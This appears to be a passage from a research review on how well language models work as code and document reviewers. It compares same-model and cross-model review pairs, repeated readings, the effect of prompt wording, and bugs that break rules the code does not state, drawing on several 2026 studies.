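The difference between same-model and cross-model pairs is more consistent over all runs. Song computed the overlap for each artifact and pair of runs, then averaged. Two fresh Opus sessions shared 52.2% of their catches, and two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59.3%. Opus and GPT-5.4 shared 46.1%, about 10 points below the average of those two figures. Opus and the lighter Gemini model shared 36.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the Gemini model was also a weaker reviewer. Song reports the comparison descriptively, without a significance test.

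Opus and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only about two of these, raising the total found from 56.7% to 58.0%. Both models found omissions harder than wrong facts: Opus reported 19% of the omissions and 48% of the wrong facts, and GPT-5.4 reported 21% and 58%. But differences between error types explain little of the overlap, since multiplying the two models' average miss rates separately for each of the five types raises the expected joint misses by only about three. Song also calculated, within each artifact, the total expected if the models missed errors independently, and the pair still found fewer. Most of the excess joint misses therefore come from differences between errors of the same type in the same text, or from errors that the matching program failed to recognise whichever model found them.

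### A stronger second reading

GPT-5.4 added 29 errors and the other Opus reading added 8, a difference of 21. Part of that difference may come from ability alone, since GPT-5.4 caught 64 errors in all and the other Opus reading caught 37 or 29. How large that part is depends on what one assumes about the overlap between readings.

Suppose first that the errors have the same order of difficulty for every reviewer. A reading that catches 37 errors would then add nothing to one that catches 56, and a reading that catches 64 would add 8. Strength would therefore explain 8 of the 21 errors.

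If misses are independent, a second reading catches the same share of the 94 remaining errors as it does of all 150. GPT-5.4 would then catch 40 of the 94, and a second Opus reading would catch 23, or 18 if Song paired runs 1 and 3. GPT-5.4 actually caught 21 more of them than the second Opus reading did, so its greater strength as a reviewer would explain 17 of the 21, or all of them if the lower Opus figure applies.

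Song made a more direct comparison, between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 readings, on the 29 artifacts without a failed session. The two GPT-5.4 readings caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82. The difference of 4.1 points was not significant (adjusted p = .184), and its confidence interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3, so mixing could add well over 4 points or nothing. Replacing both Opus readings with GPT-5.4 readings raises the catch rate from about 43% to about 52%, and mixing the models raises it to about 57%. Using GPT-5.4 for both readings therefore gives roughly 10 of the 14 points gained by mixing.

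Song's remaining comparison starts with an Opus review in the original session. Adding GPT-5.4 brought the total to 77 errors found, while adding a second Opus pass in the same session brought it to 53. But that second pass had the lowest F1 of all ten conditions, so the two added reviews again differed in strength as well as in model.

### A fresh session changes less than a new model

Many teams have a model review its own work in a fresh session, on the theory that it reviews less critically when it can still see the conversation that produced the work. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* supported this theory, with an F1 of 28.6% for fresh-session review and 24.6% for review in the original session (p = .008).

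Song later withdrew most of that claim. The significance test had used only the first run. An audit also led Song to exclude one same-session run because its origin was uncertain, which raised the same-session average to 27.1%. In the second run, same-session review did better than fresh-session review, 28.6% against 25.0%. The remaining result is that a fresh-session review does better than a second pass in the old session. But the reviews in that comparison also differed in language, because fresh sessions mostly answered in English and the original sessions continued in Korean.

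A fresh session also doesn't clearly change which errors Opus finds. Fresh and same-session Opus reviews shared 59.9% of the errors they found, slightly more than two fresh Opus reviews did. Switching from Opus to GPT-5.4 lowered the overlap to 46.1%.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested whether reviewers become more lenient when given a conversation about drafting the document under review. The test used 47 software design documents with nine planted defects each. In the main comparison, one Opus model did all the reviews in fresh sessions, but some sessions included the drafting conversation, presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange. With the conversation, reviewers caught 87.5% of the defects visible in the documents; without it, they caught 88.4%. The difference was well within the 15-point margin that Farrag had set in advance for treating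 the two as equivalent. However, a separate session had written the conversations, so the reviewers had not produced the documents they were judging.

The conversation did help reviewers find another kind of defect, missing decisions. Farrag had removed three agreed decisions from each document, 141 in all. Reviewers who saw the conversation reported 94.8% of these, compared with 62.4% for reviewers who saw only the document.

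Three fresh readings of the document alone found 79 of the 141 omissions every time, 19 some of the time and 43 never. If misses had been independent at the same average rate, all three readings would have missed only 7 or 8 omissions (by calculation). For most of these omissions, the per-defect miss probability θ was therefore close to 0 or 1, so repeated readings found few more. When two of the readings had missed an omission, the third caught it in 11 of 140 cases. But when the same model had the conversation, which supplied the missing information, it caught the 43 omissions that all three readings had missed in 110 of 129 attempts.

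Farrag also ran a Google plugin that sends a document through five review stages with different roles. With Opus, it found 9 of the 43 omissions that the single Opus readings had all missed. With another model, MiMo, and different surrounding software, it found 7. Changing both the model and the workflow caught no more of these omissions than changing the workflow alone, though each version ran only once per document.

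Song's security audit of two C libraries suggests the opposite. Three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings from the same model in different roles overlapped by 22.8% on average, compared with 15.2% for different models in the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, so the lower overlap may be partly due to the models reporting different false positives. One model also reported nothing in two of its roles on the smaller library.

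### Scoring, language and luck

The matching program could matter more than the choice of second reviewer. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), another of Song's papers, used the same 30 artifacts, 150 errors and Opus model. Its reviews were in Korean, and its matching program could handle Korean word endings. One fresh Opus reading had a recall of 52.9%, almost twice the 27.1% average in the newer experiment. Two fresh readings reached 62.0%, more than the mixed pair's 56.7%.

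The two experiments used different reviews, so they cannot be compared directly. Still, one model's recall on the same errors differed by 26 points between them because of something in the language, the scoring or the sessions. That difference is larger than the mixed pair's entire advantage of 14 points.

The language of the reviews could also have favoured GPT-5.4. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews were in English, while most reviews in the other conditions were in Korean. The program matched findings against Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus caught. Song mentions this possibility but did not measure the effect.

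Scoring mistakes also distort the measured dependence between reviewers. If the program wrongly rejects findings at random, reviewers look more independent than they are. If it can never recognise a certain error, every pair appears to miss that error together, which makes reviewers look more dependent. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, two Opus readings left 38% of the errors unreported, compared with the 22% expected if the readings were independent and had equal recall. That gives a phi of about 0.63, higher than either estimate for the Opus pair in the newer experiment, but it comes from a single run of the two-reading condition. The extra reading also had the drawback of raising the number of findings from 9.3 to 18.4 per artifact.

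The best and worst Opus runs differ by 27 catches out of 150. If a reviewer had a fixed chance of catching each error, independently of the others, two of its runs should rarely differ by more than about 15. Perhaps whole sessions go well or badly, or something about the set-up changed between runs. Either way, the same-model pair in the main comparison combines a strong run with a much weaker one.

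A smaller experiment shows how easily such variation can be mistaken for an effect. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested review pipelines on eight cases, three times each. Two of the pipelines had identical prompts for their first round, yet one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. Another difference, 22 against 14, had a p-value of .017 when Kwon treated the 24 attempts as independent, but .0625 when Kwon accounted for there being only eight cases.

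Song avoids that mistake by treating the artifact as the unit of analysis. But the confidence interval accounts only for the choice of artifacts, not the choice of runs. Other combinations of runs give totals of 44.7–56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0–42.7% for Opus pairs, so even the worst mixed pair did better than the best Opus pair. A lucky pairing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, though the combinations reuse the same few runs and none of them corrects for bias in the scoring.

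The Opus reviews also came from the earlier study, before Song collected the GPT-5.4 and Gemini reviews. Their records do not include the model's raw output, so nobody can check them against what Opus wrote, and Song calls them unverified.

### How much carries over to code

Only ten of the 30 artifacts are code, with 50 planted errors among them. The reviewers' F1 scores differ sharply by type of text.

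| F1 | Opus, fresh session | GPT-5.4, artifact only | GPT-5.4, with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Scripts | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

On code, Opus had the highest F1 of any reviewer. It beat GPT-5.4 with the request because it was more precise (46.9% against 35.6%), although GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%). The total of 85 errors covers all three kinds of text, and GPT-5.4's large lead on tutorials may explain much of what it added, so a team that reviews only code may not see the same 14 points.

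Changing the model also introduced a new kind of false positive. Song attributed 9.4% of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 false positives to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real feature or tool from the other developer did not exist. Song used keywords to classify the false positives and did not validate the classification.

Song looked for the same effect in ReaLMistake, a public collection of language-model answers with known errors. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B had each reviewed their own answers under two differently worded prompts, and Claude 3 Opus had reviewed the same answers. On 649 faulty answers, replacing one of the two same-model reviews with a Claude review changed recall by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The replacement raised recall on GPT-4's answers and lowered it on Llama's. The false positive rate moved in the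 same direction as recall in both cases, as one would expect if Claude were simply more willing than GPT-4, and less willing than Llama, to report an error. These were older models giving yes-or-no verdicts on whole answers, so the result is only weak evidence against a gain from mixing models in code review.

On these texts and with this scoring, someone who already had an Opus 4.6 review caught more planted errors by adding GPT-5.4 than by running Opus again. Song's data do not establish that the mixed pair beats GPT-5.4 used twice. They are even weaker evidence about the effect of a shared base model, because the main comparison is between running one model twice and pairing it with another vendor's model. Two products tuned from one base would fall somewhere between those cases, and the experiment included no pair known to share a base. It did include two Gemini models, which belong to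 one family. Song provides the list of errors caught in each session on request, so others could check whether the two Gemini models share more missed errors with each other than either shares with GPT-5.4.

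## Reading the same code up to forty times

Song's comparison relies on three readings per reviewer and on a matching program that may have misjudged many findings. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong had five models from two vendors read the same short Python functions, most of them eight times or more. Hidden tests determined which functions were defective, so nobody had to match findings to a list of planted errors. But a flag on a defective function counts as a catch even if it describes the wrong problem.

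### Defects that had already passed the visible tests

The functions solve tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of small programming problems. The typical task has a 41-word description and a six-line reference solution. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as the older HumanEval, and MBPP+ has 35 times as many as MBPP, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Dong gave Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, 540 of the tasks with their original tests and had it write one solution to each, then repeated the process. Neither the writer nor the reviewers saw the added tests.

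Of the 1,080 solutions, 910 passed all the tests, 60 failed the visible ones, and 110 passed the visible ones but failed the hidden ones. Dong discarded the 60, used all 110 as the defective set, and drew 150 of the 910 at random as correct controls.

This procedure selects hard defects. The visible tests exposed 60 of the 170 faulty solutions, and no reviewer saw those. The remaining defects lie in cases the visible tests don't cover. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes a solution that wrongly applies Python's set operation but passes the original HumanEval tests because their inputs are too short. Code at a merge gate has usually passed its tests too, so the selection is realistic in that respect, but it makes recall look low compared with experiments on easier defects. Dong's main reviewer flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted defects after eight readings, compared with 33 of the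 110 here. The planted defects came from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

The 110 defective solutions are also less varied than they might seem, because they come from only 56 tasks. Each task could contribute at most two, so 54 must have contributed both. Haiku failed nearly the same tasks each time, and two solutions to one task may well contain the same mistake. Dong's confidence intervals account for this by treating the task as the unit. They can't account for having only one writer, or for the possibility that these old, public tasks were in the reviewers' training data.

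### Eight readings by one model

The main reviewer was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, run in a product called CrossAudit. It was given the description, the visible tests and the solution, and it graded each of its findings as blocking or advisory. A solution counted as flagged in a reading if at least one finding was blocking. The model, instructions and code stayed the same for all eight readings, so any two of them form a same-model pair in the strict sense.

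Terra's recall rose from 10.7% to 30.0% (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 40.7%) over eight readings. If Terra had a 10.7% chance of flagging each defect in each reading, it would have flagged about 60% of them in eight readings (1 − 0.893⁸). The actual gain was much smaller because Terra was more likely to flag some defects than others.

Dong reports enough to work out how the flags fell:

1. Terra's eight readings flagged 33 defective solutions at least once. At 10.7% per reading, they made about 94 flags in all.
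2. The last reading adds only those defects that none of the other seven flagged. Averaged over all possible orders, its gain is therefore the number of defects flagged exactly once, divided by 8 × 110. Dong reports a gain of 1.93 points, which corresponds to 17 defects.
3. The other 16 defects account for the remaining 77 flags, or nearly five each out of a possible eight.

| Number of readings that flagged the defect | Defects | Expected with equal chances |
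|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 44 |
| Exactly one | 17 | 43 |
| Two or more | 16 | 23 |

Terra found a few defects in most readings, found some only occasionally, and missed most of them in every reading. However the 77 flags were spread over those 16 defects, phi for the misses of two Terra readings is between about 0.38 and 0.61, similar to the figures for Song's Opus pairs. When one reading had missed a defect, a second reading flagged it only 4–7% of the time.

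Terra's false positives, like the defects it found, were partly the same from one reading to the next. Dong's figures imply that Terra flagged about 4.5% of the correct solutions in a single reading. If every correct solution had been equally likely to be flagged each time, Terra would have flagged about 31% of them at least once in eight readings, but it flagged 16.0%.

### Why the gains shrink

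The joint miss rate for K readings by one reviewer is the average of θᴷ, just as it is the average of θ² for two. A defect with θ = 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of being missed in all eight of eight readings, while one with θ = 0.98 has about an 85% chance. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves that the equal-chances figure can be too high but never too low, however many attempts there are.

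Researchers had already seen this pattern in other uses of language models. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that a power law often describes how the share of problems solved at least once grows with the number of attempts. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially, so Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the overall growth is so slow. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual maths problems and on individual prompts meant to make a model misbehave. The average failure rate across all problems falls more slowly because a few problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt, and these make up most of the failures that remain after many attempts.

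The difference affects how many more readings it takes to halve the number of misses. If each reading had the same 10.7% chance of catching every defect, about six more would always be enough. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the total number of readings by a fixed factor, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. That factor is four if, for example, the miss rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings.

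Terra's gains were shrinking, but that does not mean it had reached a limit. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the eighth reading added less than one point, and it added nearly two. Even a flatter curve would not prove that Terra had reached a limit. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two imaginary reviewers with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between readings, 0.1. One has some chance of finding every item and eventually finds them all, while the other never gets past 52.6% because it has no chance of finding the rest. To tell which kind of reviewer it had, a team would need to know how the chance of success varies across items, including those where it is very small.

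Repeated searches of larger programs also fall well short of the equal-chances figure. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, and had models search the code as it stood before the fixes. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, found 15.9% of the bugs in an average run and 26.7% in five runs together. If every bug had been equally likely to be found, five runs would have found about 58%. Errors in the list of bugs may explain some of the shortfall, since a hand check of 100 entries rejected 12, and a model is unlikely to report a listed bug that isn't real.

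In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, re-reading added even less. The tested model configurations found 158 known vulnerabilities at least once in five identical runs, and found 134 of those in all five. Only 22 of their 161 other findings appeared every time. Extra runs therefore mostly added findings that did not match the reference list of known vulnerabilities. Some of those findings may still have been real, because the reference list was the output of Snyk's own scanner.

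Without a list of the defects in the code, a team can easily assume that scans which keep finding the same defects have found them all. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, with the model GPT-5 mini. Together the ten scans produced 243 distinct findings, and five scans recovered 85.7% of these on average. That total leaves out everything the ten scans missed, and the paper warns that reproducibility is not the same as recall, the share of actual defects found.

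### What two more models added

Dong then pooled Terra's eight readings with eight by Haiku 4.5, the model that wrote the code, and four by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort. The twenty readings flagged 48.2% of the defective solutions and 36.0% of the correct ones. (Dong calls this a pool of three families, but a "family" there is a reviewer with its settings, and two of these three come from one vendor.)

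On their own, Terra flagged 33 of the 110 defective solutions, Haiku 19 and Astra 36. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed about 43 of the 110 (39%). In fact, all three missed 57 (52%). So reviewers from two vendors missed the same defects more often than they would by chance, as one would expect if some of these defects are hard for all the models.

The pool's extra 18 points of recall over Terra alone look less impressive beside its extra false positives. Haiku and Astra together flagged 20 of the 77 defective solutions that Terra had never flagged, or 26%. They also flagged 30 of the 126 correct solutions that Terra had never flagged, or 24%. Flagging a quarter of the remaining code at random would have done about as well. Terra's own later readings were more selective. On average, they flagged 22% of the defective solutions that a first reading had left and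 12% of the correct ones. (These shares are arithmetic from Dong's totals and have no confidence intervals.)

At least 14 of the 30 extra false positives came from Haiku, since Astra flagged only 16 correct solutions in total. Astra was also a better reviewer than Terra, the other OpenAI model. With four readings each, Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the defective solutions, with almost the same false positive rate. Its contribution to the pool may therefore come as much from greater ability as from missing different defects. The study does not establish whether Terra and Astra share a base model, so their results can't show how sharing one affects which defects reviewers miss.

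PROBE offers more direct evidence that models find the same defects hard. Paina and colleagues grouped the bugs by how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found them, then measured how often other models found the bugs in each group. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna never found and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found every time. Differences between types of bug do not explain this, since picking bugs at random within each type would have given only 12–17%. The models came from several vendors, but all used the same division of files and the same background document on each project, which could have made some bugs harder for all of them.

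### A Claude reviewer that flagged four defects

In Dong's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same vendor as Haiku, flagged 4 of the 110 defective solutions in eight readings, while Terra flagged 33. The difference of 26.4 percentage points (confidence interval 15.6 to 37.3) is the largest between reviewers in the study. Claude models may overlook the mistakes that Claude models make, but Sonnet and Terra also differed in two other ways.

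Sonnet used a stricter threshold for blocking and flagged only 5 of the 150 correct solutions, while Terra flagged 24. When Dong also counted advisory findings, Sonnet's count was higher than Terra's.

| After eight readings | Sonnet: defective | Sonnet: correct | Terra: defective | Terra: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |

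Sonnet raised some concern about well over half the defective solutions but usually graded it as advisory. Nobody checked whether those concerns described the real failures. Sonnet also flagged correct code far more often than Terra did under the looser rule, so neither row shows the two at equal false positive rates.

The two models' readings also varied by different amounts. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time. CrossAudit set the temperature to 0 for the Claude models but didn't set one for Terra. Terra gained 19.3 points between its first and eighth readings, while Sonnet gained 3.0. After one reading, they were only 10.1 points apart.

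Haiku, which also ran at temperature 0, flagged about 15.5% of the defective solutions in one reading, more than Terra's 10.7%. After eight readings, Haiku had reached only 17.3%, while Terra had reached 30.0%. Which reviewer has the higher recall therefore depends on the number of readings. Dong ran no comparison at equal temperatures, so the difference may come from the model, the temperature, or both.

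Haiku's result also counts against the shared blind spot as the main explanation for Sonnet's low score. Haiku wrote the defective code, so a shared blind spot should affect it most. Yet at the same temperature, it flagged nearly five times as many of the defects as Sonnet. This evidence is only suggestive, because Haiku also flagged more of the correct code.

The overlap between Sonnet and Terra doesn't help either. They missed 74 of the same defects, exactly what independence predicts, but because Sonnet caught only four, the number had to be between 73 and 77. If a reviewer blocks very little, it catches too few defects for us to measure whether it misses the same ones as another reviewer.

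### One more sentence in the instructions

Terra was also the reviewer in Dong's test of the added sentence, which told reviewers to look for what the visible tests do not cover. With that sentence, Terra flagged 25 of the 56 solutions, up from 10. It flagged 16 that it had missed before and no longer flagged one. The weights were the same in both conditions, so Terra probably missed most of those 16 because of its instructions, not because it couldn't recognise the problem.

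With eight readings, the sentence raised the number of defective solutions flagged from 33 to 67 of 110. It also raised the false positive rate from 16.0% to 36.7%, which is very high for a merge gate. The pool of Terra, Haiku and Astra had almost the same false positive rate, so the two approaches are easy to compare.

| | Readings | Defective solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
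| Three models, original instructions | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Terra alone, with the added sentence | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |

On these functions, one sentence raised recall more than two extra models did. Dong did not test this difference, and the confidence intervals for the two recall figures overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The same sentence also helped Sonnet, a model from the other vendor. It raised Sonnet's recall by 20.9 points over four readings and its false positive rate by 8.0 points. Both Terra and Sonnet had been leaving defects unflagged because they lacked the same instruction. If a team gives all its reviewers one prompt, a missing instruction can make them miss the same defects, and switching one reviewer to a different base model won't supply that instruction.

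More flags do not guarantee better code. When Haiku revised its solutions once in response to Terra's reviews, the added sentence raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 12.1. Some defective solutions may also have been flagged for the wrong reason. Dong kept the text of only one Terra reading under the original instructions. In that reading, Terra flagged nine defective solutions but described the actual failure in only five to seven.

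### The 32 defects that no reading flagged

The twenty pooled readings left 57 defective solutions unflagged. Adding Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.8 and Terra with the extra sentence brought the total to forty readings and reduced the number unflagged to 32. Dong describes this as six families, but in this report's terms it is five models from two vendors, with one model given two sets of instructions.

| Reviewer | Readings | Defective solutions flagged |
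|---|---|---|
| Terra, original instructions | 8 | 33 |
| Terra, with the added sentence | 8 | 67 |
| Astra | 4 | 36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 | not given separately |
| All | 40 | 78 |

Terra with the added sentence found 67 of the 78 defects on its own. The other 32 readings, by five models, added only 11. The fall from 57 to 32 is therefore poor evidence for mixing base models, because the change of instructions may have produced most of it. The other models were not necessarily redundant, though, since Terra also flagged many false positives in finding those 67.

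The remaining 32 defects may still be findable. If each reading had a 5% chance of finding a defect, forty independent readings would all miss it about 13% of the time. Half of the forty were also Claude readings at temperature 0, where Haiku and Sonnet mostly repeated their own answers, so there were effectively fewer than forty independent readings.

The 32 cases also cannot show how much of the overlap in misses comes from a shared base model, because all the reviewers worked from the same descriptions and visible tests, and all but one had the same instructions. Two models acting as raters judged that in 25 of the 32, the description does not settle what the hidden tests expect. A different base model would not supply the missing information.

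## Bugs that break a rule the code does not state

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes bugs that violate rules every program should follow, such as memory safety, from bugs that violate rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". In principle, a reviewer can find the first kind from the code alone, but it needs to know the program's rule to find the second. If neither the code nor the material around it states the rule, the reviewer must infer it or know it from training. Such a bug may therefore be hard for any reviewer to find, regardless of the reviewer's base model.

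Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, looked for such misses in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Reviewers read each function five times with a neutral prompt and no statement of what the code should do. Separately, each function had an executable specification, a set of examples that a tool runs as tests. One example requires a request for page 1 of ten items, at five per page, to return items 6 to 10 (the first page is page 0). The tests caught all fifteen bugs, as expected, because whoever wrote them already knew what each bug was.

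### From textbook mistakes to trade conventions

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages and a mistake in the century rule for leap years. Claude caught every bug every time it read the code. Zietsman had expected it to miss some, and concluded that shared blind spots are more likely where a bug breaks a convention that programmers don't generally know.

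The bugs in the second experiment therefore broke conventions of particular trades. Claude was again the only reviewer.

| What the function gets wrong | Readings that caught it |
|---|---|
| Insurance: divides by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number | 5 of 5 |
| Tax: applies one flat rate instead of a rate for each bracket | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance: waits for both the hour limit and the cycle limit instead of either | 5 of 5 |
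| Start-up shares: bases the option pool on the company's value after an investment instead of before | 4 of 5 |
| Interest rates: interpolates linearly instead of log-linearly | 0 of 5 |

The interest-rate function would be sound code in another setting, and it is wrong only because it breaks a bond-market convention. In all five readings, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted and declared the implementation correct.

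Zietsman thinks Claude caught the first three bugs because the code contained clues. A fixed 365, for example, looks suspicious to anyone. He offered this explanation after seeing the results, but two accidents support it. In an earlier run, comments in the functions stated the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comments. Zietsman replaced those comments before the run in the table. In the third experiment, one function imported a date tool it never used. The coding assistant Amazon Q caught that function's bug in all five readings with the import and in two of five after Zietsman removed it, which raised Q's estimated θ for that bug from 0 to 0.6.

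### Five bugs and four reviewers

The third experiment compared four products: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini command-line tool and Amazon Q, which Zietsman reports was running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison therefore varied model, vendor and surrounding software together. The software mattered in at least one case, because Gemini's tool opened the experiment's specification files before answering, so Zietsman ran it again without access to them.

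| Function | Field | Tests | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reserve fuel | Aviation (ICAO) | caught | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Gas day | Energy (NAESB) | caught | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | Healthcare (ICD-10-CM) | caught | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Ship number check | Maritime (IMO) | caught | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity cost | Utility billing | caught | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

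The fuel function gives jets a 45-minute reserve and piston aircraft a 30-minute reserve, which is the reverse of the official rule. In all five readings, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official ones. This is worse than not mentioning them, because a developer could take it as confirmation that the code is correct. The diagnosis function breaks the rule that a code for an external cause of injury cannot be the principal diagnosis, and no reviewer came close to stating that rule.

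Claude and Amazon Q, which belong to the same family, both missed the fuel and diagnosis bugs, but Claude always caught the ship-number bug and Amazon Q never did. Claude and Codex belong to different families, yet their scores were identical on all five bugs. They should have differed on some if reviewers from different families missed bugs independently.

The expected joint miss rates, calculated from the table, show how little a second reviewer would have added.

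| Pair | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 40% | 16% |
| Claude and Codex | 40% | 16% |
| Claude and Amazon Q | 40% | 29% |
| Claude and Gemini | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini twice | 20% | 4% |

Adding Codex or Amazon Q to Claude would catch nothing new. Adding Gemini would catch the fuel bug, but Gemini alone caught everything that any of the four reviewers caught. The four appear to share one order of difficulty for the bugs and to differ only in how many they catch. Phi is 1 for Claude and Codex and 0.51 for Claude and Amazon Q. But 0.51 is the highest value possible given Claude's and Amazon Q's unequal miss rates, so it doesn't show that their misses are less closely related.

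Five bugs are too few to settle the matter. If Claude and Codex had each missed two bugs at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they missed the same two. If the bugs that each reviewer missed in every reading were also random, there would be about a one in ten chance that all four reviewers had at least one in common. Zietsman calls the twenty failures on the diagnosis rule the strongest single finding, but they are twenty readings of one bug. Repeating the readings added little, because all five had the same result in 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug. The bugs were included to test the hypothesis, so the miss rates cannot be applied to ordinary code. Zietsman describes the results as directional.

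Claude and Amazon Q are the closest thing here to two products from one base model. Zietsman describes Q as tuned from an Anthropic base model and suggests that the tuning narrowed its general knowledge. But Q's model was an older version than the Claude reviewer's, and it ran in different software. Either difference could explain why Q missed more bugs.

### A miss does not prove that the knowledge is missing

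Zietsman infers from the four reviewers' failures that the diagnosis rule was absent from all their training data. But the rule is in published coding guidelines, and a model reviewing code can fail to use information that it would give if asked.

In an informal experiment reported in Vagabond Research's newsletter *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten situations that commonly cause failures in production, then reviewed it, over 3,000 trials. They caught the critical failures 13% of the time, but described them every time when asked directly. For example, one function retries failed requests after the same waits for every client, so thousands of clients can retry at once and overload a server. The models usually approved it, but when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once, they all explained the problem and recommended the usual fix of randomising the waits.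 The question gives away much of the answer, but the responses also show that the models had the relevant facts.

Models also miss defects for reasons unrelated to unstated rules. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested models on 2,269 real review tasks from changes that went through several rounds of comments and revision. The models were more likely to miss defects that were complex in meaning or not very noticeable. They also lost track of defects from earlier rounds and confused resolved problems with new ones. A model that tracks long histories better could avoid these last two mistakes, so changing the base model may reduce them even if it doesn't help with unstated rules.

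### The same model with and without the rule

A more direct test is to give one model the missing rule and see whether it then finds the bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) does this for logic bugs, which occur when software breaks implicit rules for how it should work. The benchmark has 21 known bugs from four software projects, nine of them in the database SQLite, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

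The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix. In half the trials, they also gave it the rule that the bug broke. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as found if any of them made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently. Each method had three runs per bug, and the figures below give the share of bugs found in at least one of the three runs.

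| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running the program on many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (solving for inputs that reach a given branch) | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Mythos 5 missed ten bugs in code review when it was not given the rule, and only one when it was. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model could recognise nearly all of these violations once it knew what to check. Anthropic's researchers likewise describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as the remaining challenge.

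The gap of nine bugs probably overstates what an ordinary specification would add. For each bug, the researchers supplied exactly the rule it broke, which also narrowed the model's search. A real specification contains many rules, and the code obeys most of them.

Models still found some of these bugs without being given the missing rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Stronger models seem to infer more of the rules from the code, so changing the model can help, even within one vendor's line. Some of the improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed afterwards. Stronger models also found more of a set of nine bugs that no model recalled, though this is a very small sample.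 Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

All nine models in that comparison came from Anthropic, and the totals don't show whether two models missed the same bugs. The test supports the idea that a missing rule can cause reviewers to miss bugs, but it doesn't measure how much of the overlap in misses between different vendors' reviewers comes from this.

### What Dong's task descriptions left open

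*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports evidence on that overlap from two vendors' reviewers. Terra, Haiku and Astra all left the same 57 defective functions unflagged. Dong's two model raters both classified 44 of these (77%, confidence interval 62% to 91%) as undetermined, meaning that the task description does not settle the result that the hidden tests expect.

At least one of Dong's forty readings flagged 43 of the 68 defects that both raters called undetermined. All forty missed the remaining 25 (37%), compared with 7 of the other 42 defects in the set (17%). The difference fits the idea that missing rules cause shared misses, though they don't always do so.

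The raters are the weak point, and neither was human. One was the Claude agent that ran the study and knew its hypotheses, and the other was Astra, one of the reviewers under test. They judged the defects after the results were in, and reversed an earlier classification of the same defects as untested edge cases.

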